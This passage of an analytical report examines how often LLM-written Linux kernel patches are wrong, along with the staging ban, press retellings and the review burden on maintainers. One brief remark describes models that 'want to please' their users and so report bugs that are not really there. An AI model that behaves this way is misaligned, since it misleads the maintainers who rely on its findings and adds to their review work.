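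Samuel's account is harder to reconcile with the March figures. Nearly all of the 60 findings in March were at least "relatively real", whereas a false-finding rate of a quarter to a third would mean that 15 to 20 of them were false. The difference in task could explain much of this. An ignored error is a fault no matter who can trigger it, so a tool that looks for simple error conditions can more easily produce valid findings. A security bug must also be within an attacker's reach. A missing length check is not a vulnerability if an earlier function has already checked the length, but a model that reads only the later function will report it anyway. Kroah-Hartman warned in his slides that the models "want to please you", which would matter more when the user asks for something serious. He may also have become stricter after a summer of reading other people's reports.

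In his June slides, Kroah-Hartman wrote that open models on a user's own machine "will find/fix almost all issues", which sounds more optimistic than any of these figures. That can be true of a model that gets a third of its patches wrong, if somebody tests each patch and asks again after a failure. If the tries were independent, at least one patch in three would be right 96% of the time. But a model that misunderstands a driver once will probably do so again, and the method only works if someone can recognise a wrong patch.

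### Why the figures are not a trend

The table can't establish whether the tools got better or worse, because the task, the models and the people who selected the patches all changed from one statement to the next. In date order, the error rate seems to stay at a third from March to early August and then fall to a quarter in eight days. But if the quarter comes from the message of 14 July, it belongs before the two summer statements of a third, and the tools seem to get worse. An average over all LLM patches should also be lower in quality than the work of the best models, so a third and a quarter could both have been true on the same day.

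The fall from a third to a quarter could also be due to chance. Only the March figure comes with a number of patches. If the quarter came from a second batch of 60, it would mean 15 wrong patches instead of 20, a difference of about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. An 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 470 patches in each batch.

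The duplicate reports that Tarreau and Torvalds described can also affect the average error rate. According to Samuel, Kroah-Hartman said the duplicates arise because a public LLM service passes on what one user has found to others who ask similar questions, and he advised people to treat anything they type into such a service as public. Misc, a reader of Samuel's post, suggested that everyone is just making the same kinds of request to the same four or five models. That seems more likely because it doesn't require sharing between users. Either way, one common mistake can reach the list many times and raise the error rate a maintainer sees, even if the models are no worse than before.

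Showing a trend would require testing a series of models on the same code, with the same prompt and judge. Kroah-Hartman has not published such a comparison. Shehada and colleagues came closer when they ran the same agent on the same bugs with two generations of GPT models.

### A case study with no error rate

The South Korean slides also contain the most impressive result Kroah-Hartman has cited, the 108 verified critical findings from 200 targets in the anonymous case study. Eleven sessions ran at once for three days, and the $10,000 paid for tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for.

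That is $50 per target and about $93 per verified finding. If all 11 sessions ran day and night, each target got about four hours of one session's time. The price is very low for critical security bugs, but it excludes the labour of checking the findings, which may have cost more than the tokens.

The 108 findings are those that remained after verification, and the slide omits how many there were before. If the model reported 144 problems, a quarter of them were false, which matches the rate given later in the same talk. If it reported 1,080, nine out of ten were false. The slide also does not define "target" or "critical", or identify who verified the findings. A target could have been a whole program or a single file, and nothing on the slide indicates that any of them were in the kernel. The case study is an anecdote, because its author is anonymous and its data are unpublished. It makes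 the claim that a cheap search can find many serious bugs believable, but it cannot support or contradict any of the error rates.

The rest of the talk gives a reason to use such tools despite their errors. On one slide, Kroah-Hartman put the "mean time to exploit" at 63 days in 2018, five days in 2024 and minus seven days in 2026. The negative number presumably means attackers now tend to use a flaw about a week before the public learns of it. He gave no source for these numbers. If they are roughly right, a developer who discards every third or fourth result still gains by finding the rest before attackers do. He expected a "rough 18 months" while projects dealt with bugs they had neglected for decades. He compared this period to the arrival of fuzzers and static analysis tools, which also produced many reports at first.

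He seems to have taken the same position in September at Kernel Recipes, a conference for kernel developers. The organisers' post (Kernel Recipes, 2026) gives his main point about LLMs as "DON'T PANIC" and ends by mentioning ten bugs fixed and one hour of kernel development. He may have fixed them during the session, but the post does not make this clear, and no fuller account is known. It also mentions no failed attempts, so the ten bugs can't be used to work out a success rate.

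### The staging rule

In the notice of 3 August, Kroah-Hartman mainly announced that he would automatically reject LLM patches for staging, which he maintains, unless they fixed real security bugs. This does not cover the rest of the kernel. In his social-media post he applied the rule to patches that an LLM had "generated or assisted", so contributors cannot get round it by editing the model's code.

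According to unclestephen, a recent influx of LLM patches prompted the notice. The drivers in staging need a lot of simple work, such as tidying code layout or replacing calls to outdated functions. LLMs can do much of this, as could older tools. Kroah-Hartman pointed out that the developers could have cleaned up all the formal faults automatically if that had been the aim. They leave easy tasks there on purpose so that newcomers can practise preparing a patch, sending it to a mailing list and answering a reviewer.

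According to Linux Pro Magazine, he wrote that anyone who uses an LLM to clean up this code is "EXPLICITLY defeating the whole purpose" of staging. He compared the directory to a gym, where people go to build their own abilities. He thought LLMs were becoming suitable for heavy work, but that the people using them should already know enough to judge the results.

He also warned contributors not to hide their use of an LLM, because maintainers might see it as an attempt to deceive them. When someone asked on social media what would stop people from trying until one patch slipped through, he answered that it was "very obvious" when a newcomer was using an LLM. He has no way to count the LLM-written patches he doesn't recognize, so this may be true only of the ones he catches.

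The exception for security bugs applies only if the sender has tested the patch on the actual hardware the driver controls, describes the test, and is ready to prove that the bug can be reproduced and could affect a user. Few people own the devices that staging drivers are written for, so most LLM users will not be able to meet these conditions.

The second condition matters as much as the first, because the extra `kfree()` in the invented driver would pass a test on real hardware unless the tester also reproduced the bug. Hardware testing is better at catching the opposite mistake, a patch that fixes the bug but stops the device from working. A strict length check, for example, would have done this to many USB printers.

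Kroah-Hartman's reason for the ban is almost entirely about training newcomers. It would be just as good if LLMs never made a mistake, since a newcomer learns no more from submitting a model's perfect patch than from submitting a bad one. The error rate matters for the exception. He cited the figure of at least a third immediately before demanding a hardware test, to explain why a sender's word is not enough. If the tools were perfect, he could drop the test and keep the ban, though he would probably have written much the same rule if they were wrong half the time.

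## How developers and the press received the figure

The March figure spread through news sites, blogs and forums within days of the interview, and some of the retellings changed it.

### Retellings that changed the claim

*Linux Kernel Maintainer Linus Torvalds Reports AI-Generated Bug Reports* (gentic.news, 29 March 2026) is the least accurate account. It attributes Kroah-Hartman's remarks to Linus Torvalds and places them at an Open Source Summit. Torvalds did speak about AI at a summit of that name, but in May, after the article appeared. The article doesn't mention Kroah-Hartman, the 60 patches or the third that were wrong. It describes AI tools as "generating correct patches that can be accepted into the mainline kernel", although the patches still needed work. The page is labelled "AI-Generated" and has a note about three verified sources, but the three entries in its source list are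 fragments of its own text, such as "What Happened The".

AI Beat's longer post gets the speaker and the numbers right, but it also suggests that two-thirds is about what a junior engineer would manage in an unfamiliar part of the kernel. The post gives no source for this comparison, and Kroah-Hartman did not make it in the passage about the patches. The post also omits the cleanup, changelogs and integration work, so a reader could easily think 40 patches were ready to send.

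PC Gamer quotes the figure correctly but leaves out the same qualification. It also presents the quotation as an example of AI's usefulness for tasks "such as code reviews", although the tool in this experiment wrote patches. The article's writer, a self-described AI sceptic, accepts that the tools are useful but complains about the energy and memory chips they consume.

In a thread on Lemmy, a discussion site, at least one reader made the opposite error, saying that even the good patches needed "reams" of human work. The user who had started the thread, inari, asked where that came from and quoted the whole passage, including the sentence about cleanup. The passage lists three kinds of work but not how much of each was needed, so it supports neither "ready to use" nor "reams".

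### What readers said at the time

Most direct reactions to the interview were about whether AI is useful to programmers, and few readers discussed the number. In a comment on Slashdot's summary, LainTouko argued that LLMs are unreliable by design, which does little harm when they only point out possible problems that a person can dismiss, but becomes harmful when people trust them. This argument applies better to findings than to patches, because checking a false finding only takes some of a developer's time, while accepting a plausible but wrong patch adds a new bug to the kernel.

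Another reader, Kisai, suspected that compilers already warn about many of the bugs AI reports. Others answered that Kroah-Hartman knows how to write code, and that compilers miss many logic and memory errors. Keltor called AI a valid tool but reported still having to "basically check everything". Another commenter, dragisha, thought the main question was whether the tools could ever earn back their cost, since competition from China was keeping prices artificially low. Kroah-Hartman gave no cost for his experiment, so readers can't answer that question from the March figure.

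On Lemmy, inari's opening comment called the headline stupid but the article interesting, and got 79 votes for and 2 against. Another comment, which said AI-driven development had become reliably better than the average human, got 24 for and 27 against. One reply said people had been making the same claim six months earlier. When a developer with 30 years' experience reported that their company had stopped hiring juniors, RuBisCO asked, "Besides the senior, who can discern error from function?" That question bears on the March figure, which exists only because someone with decades of kernel experience could sort the patches.

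In June a small Hacker News thread reused Slashdot's headline for the interview. An occasional kernel contributor praised Sashiko, the AI patch reviewer, for catching obscure race conditions and checking a driver's timing against the chip's datasheet. Another participant wondered whether anything in a three-month-old article about AI could still be relevant.

### Forty fixes from a careless prompt

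The case for being impressed is that Kroah-Hartman got about 40 sound fixes with little effort, from one prompt he considered stupid. Nearly all of the other 20 patches pointed to bugs that were at least fairly real, so a developer could discard the code and still use the finding. A more careful prompt might have produced better results. The bugs were small, but such bugs can remain in the kernel for many years.

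Torvalds made a similar argument in May, though about AI-found bugs in general, not the 60 patches. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*, he called such bugs "short-term pain" with a long-term benefit, since "the real problem is all the bugs you didn't find". He estimated that the last two releases had about 20% more commits than earlier ones, which he attributed to AI tools becoming good enough for many people over the previous six months. He also described a "love-hate relationship" with AI.

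Torvalds's view of the technology had been fairly steady. Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes him in November 2025 as saying, "It's just another tool, guys," and reports that by September 2026 he was using LLMs in his own kernel work. Between those dates, irogers, a user of the kernel developers' social-media server, posted extracts from two of Torvalds's mailing-list messages. Torvalds wrote that some AI reports were great and found subtle, real bugs, while others "are very much not", and that human bug reports varied in much the same way. He also wrote that anyone who thought all AI was slop was "in denial about the current state". Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, reports that in July, after a dispute that began over Sashiko, Torvalds said Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects".

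Torvalds publishes a release candidate, or rc, of the next kernel each week until it is ready, and by the second half of the year AI had become part of his announcements. In August he called the size of 7.2-rc7 the "new normal", with many of its fixes "due to review by various AI tools", according to Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates*. He was not "exactly thrilled" about the size. A week earlier he had called rc6 the biggest in years by number of commits, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*.

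In his 7.4-rc2 announcement on 8 November, Torvalds wrote that "various AI fixes" had driven much of the release, and that he would stop repeating this because people could take it for granted. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes him on BPF, the part of the kernel that lets users run small, sandboxed programs inside it. BPF's lead developer, Alexei Starovoitov, had told him that fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. "That sounds lovely if true," Torvalds wrote. He thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that the situation might be starting to improve.

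If Starovoitov is right, the BPF developers are working through their backlog, as an optimist in March would have hoped. This is weaker evidence that AI writes good patches, because an "AI fix" can be either a patch that a model wrote or a person's patch for a bug that a model found. His August wording, about review by AI tools, suggests that he often meant the second kind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) points out that he did not identify which patches came from AI. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* nonetheless describes BPF as receiving more "AI-written fixes" than bug reports. Torvalds had compared all fixes with new reports, so this retelling makes the same kind of unsupported inference as some of those in March.

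Torvalds's remarks about the size of releases were not measurements either. In September he joked that AI was to blame for another large release candidate, 7.3-rc2. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* counted 615 commits from 292 contributors in it and noted that Torvalds had offered no figure or diagnosis of his own. Automated updates made with Coccinelle, a tool much older than LLMs, accounted for much of the size of the first 7.4 release candidate, the largest in the kernel's history.

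### Somebody has to find the bad third

The 20 wrong patches were not labeled, so anyone who wanted the 40 right ones had to examine all 60 closely, because a patch with one harmful extra line can look more careful than the correct version. Kroah-Hartman could do this himself, but when someone less experienced sends such patches to a mailing list, a reviewer has to do it for them. From this point of view, "two-thirds right" measures how much work the tool makes for other people.

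Lorenzo Stoakes, the memory-management developer who had warned in January about a flood of AI-made patch series, announced on 10 November that he would stop reviewing patches outside the areas he maintains. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quotes his explanation that, with so many AI-generated series arriving, "I unfortunately lack the bandwidth". The headline goes a little too far, since he kept his work as a maintainer. According to Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* (2026), a French report, he gave up reviewing the core of memory management, the code that reclaims memory, and the related Rust code. Two colleagues, Mike Rapoport and David Hildenbrand, supported him.

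Stoakes told The Register that he used to see AI patches about once a week, then every day, and that they now made up half of what he reviewed. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying half "if not more". This is one reviewer's impression of the volume, and it doesn't show how many of the patches were wrong. His e-mail complained about the volume, which would be a problem even if the patches were correct. Goodtech reports that in July he had described the danger as two or three people having to deal with 1,000 sloppy contributions.

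In the exchange with irogers, Stoakes wrote that he used LLMs every day and that they were good at review, sometimes "superhuman" at tedious work such as tracing how several conditions combine. He estimated that about half of Sashiko's comments on memory-management patches were useful. But he thought LLMs were terrible at "creative things like generating code", and did not expect that to change. The March figure is some evidence against this view, at least for code that needs little creativity, such as a missing error check. Dishonesty angered him most. In a spring post about undeclared AI changes to the documentation, he objected to people lying about having done the work and wasting maintainers' time.

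Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, described a similar case soon after the Assisted-by tag was introduced. A newcomer had sent many machine-generated patches to fill gaps in the memory-management documentation. A few reviewers asked sharp questions and got no answer. Corbet observed that in the past, someone who had written that many pages by hand would have cared enough to defend them. He sees the difficulty of getting a patch accepted as partly an "are you serious?" test, and he doubted that people who send code they did not write, and probably don't understand, would stay to fix its problems.

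One reply to Corbet was that people have always submitted half-finished work and then disappeared, and that AI has only automated this. Another was that most open-source projects never had contributors who stayed, so their maintainers take responsibility for whatever they accept. His worry also applies less to the kind of patch Kroah-Hartman got in March, because a seven-line fix to an error path may never need another change, whereas documentation has to be kept up to date. Still, someone has to answer the maintainer's questions about the fix.

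Torvalds does not always welcome a correct fix. In May, according to the technology site Neowin, he promised to be "a bit more hardnosed" late in the release cycle because a fifth release candidate was so large. At that stage he wants fixes for regressions, things that used to work and no longer do, and he wants non-critical fixes for old bugs to come earlier. Many of the 40 correct patches were probably non-critical fixes for old bugs, so they would have been unwelcome late in the cycle. He had also complained that month about people who send an AI-generated report and then ignore questions, and he asked them to write a patch and add some value of their own.

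### The old network drivers

In April the maintainer Andrew Lunn proposed removing old network drivers to reduce the work of fixing them. His patch series, *Remove a number of ISA and PCMCIA Ethernet drivers* (Lunn, 2026), had 18 patches that touched 40 files and deleted 27,646 lines. The drivers were for network cards that plug into slots new computers have long lacked, and most of the hardware dated from the last century. Lunn explained that the drivers had been little trouble until recently, but that "newbies using AI and fuzzers" were now finding faults in them, and that fixing these made little sense if nobody was known to use the drivers.

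Unlike the objection about wrong patches, this one applies even if every report is accurate and every patch correct, because reviewing patches to code that no machine runs wastes the reviewer's time. Some of the 40 correct patches in March may have been for such code.

In the same thread, Thain (2026) countered that AI helps to resolve issues as well as find them, and that if no actual user had noticed the faults, only AI, there was no good reason to remove the drivers. Byron Stanoszek, a user of one of the drivers, had written the day before that several hundred industrial PCs, fitted with 3Com cards more than 15 years earlier, still relied on it.

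Another participant, Daniel Palmer, half-jokingly suggested marking such drivers as code "only crazy people use" and ignoring untested AI patches for them. Laight (2026) asked whether the kernel's existing EXPERT or BROKEN label would do. Marking the drivers this way would have kept them for people like Stanoszek and spared reviewers the untested patches, but real bugs in them would have gone unfixed.

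Readers of Maruccia's news report *Linux may drop legacy network drivers amid surge in AI-generated bug reports* were just as divided. One complained that working drivers had to go because some "researcher" had managed to run an automated scan. Another thought unused drivers should go because attackers would exploit old code if they could, and that maintainers should scan their own code before strangers did. A third replied that the tools give different answers on different runs, so a maintainer's scans might never produce the report that somebody else sends.

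Jakub Kicinski merged a version of the series in *Merge branch 'remove-a-number-of-isa-and-pcmcia-ethernet-drivers'*, which kept Lunn's explanation that each driver had its own patch so that developers could restore it if a user with the hardware offered to maintain it. The site devtake links the same flood of reports to wider removals in Linux 7.1, including the code for ISDN telephone lines and amateur radio. However, devtake is a weak source for the motive, and the age of that code may have been enough reason to remove it.

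Old drivers that attract attention from AI tools are not always removed. In June, when someone proposed another batch of removals, Lunn (2026) asked in *drivers* for a justification of each one. He pointed out that some network drivers previously considered for removal still had users, and that one had gained a new maintainer.

### When checking costs more than writing

Whether a batch like the one in March saves time depends on how long it takes to check a patch. Nobody has published checking times for the 60 patches, so all the times below are invented.

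Suppose each correct patch saves a developer 45 minutes of writing, so 40 correct patches save 30 hours. If checking takes 20 minutes per patch, checking all 60 takes 20 hours, and the developer gains 10 hours. If checking takes 40 minutes per patch, checking all 60 takes 40 hours, and the developer loses 10 hours. The developer breaks even at 30 minutes per patch.

More generally, if a share *p* of the patches are right, each right one saves *w* minutes and each check takes *c* minutes, the batch saves time when

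*p* × *w* > *c*

The number of patches doesn't affect the break-even point, so a bigger batch only increases the gain or loss. Allowing for chance, the success rate in March was between about 54% and 77%. With *w* at 45 minutes, that puts the break-even checking time between 24 and 35 minutes per patch. Checking time matters at least as much as the success rate, and it varies widely. An expert may need two minutes to review a fix for a missing check in a familiar driver, but a locking change in unfamiliar code can take a day.

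Different assumptions can shift the result either way. If each right patch needs 15 minutes of cleanup and a new changelog, the saving drops to 30 minutes and the break-even point to 20. But the calculation so far leaves out the time the tool saves by finding the bugs. If a person would have needed 15 minutes to find each of the 60, the tool saves another 15 hours, and the break-even point rises to 35 minutes even with the cleanup included. A single wrong patch that slips through and takes someone ten hours to debug would cancel the whole gain in the 20-minute case.

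Kroah-Hartman both typed the prompt and judged the results, so in March the same person saved time on writing patches and spent time checking them. On a mailing list, these are usually different people. Suppose a contributor sends all 60 patches unchecked and the maintainer needs 20 minutes to check each one. The contributor gets 40 correct patches without spending 30 hours writing them, and the maintainer has 20 hours of extra work. Together they save 10 hours, but the maintainer still loses 20. The 30 hours are also saved only if the contributor would otherwise have written the patches by hand. Many people who send AI patches would have written nothing, and then the time spent checking is all additional work, which benefits any users of the repaired code.

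If five people run similar prompts on the same code, the maintainer may have to spend 100 hours checking the results, much of it on duplicates, and none of the five sees that total.

The contributor can take over part of this work by checking the patches first. With the same numbers, that takes 20 hours, so the contributor still saves 10 hours compared with writing 40 patches by hand. If the check catches every wrong patch, the maintainer receives 40 good ones and needs 13 hours and 20 minutes, the same as for 40 hand-written patches of equal difficulty. Kroah-Hartman shifts work to the contributor in this way by requiring a hardware test before he accepts an LLM's security fix for staging.

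Maintainers can also try to make checking faster. The networking maintainers, whom Kicinski called "completely overwhelmed" in August, are trying this by having several models review patches. If that cut the human work from 40 minutes a patch to 25, the hypothetical batch would go from a loss of 10 hours to a gain of 5. But telling contributors to check first does little to help those who can't tell a right patch from a wrong one, and maintainers still have to decide which of the models' comments to believe.
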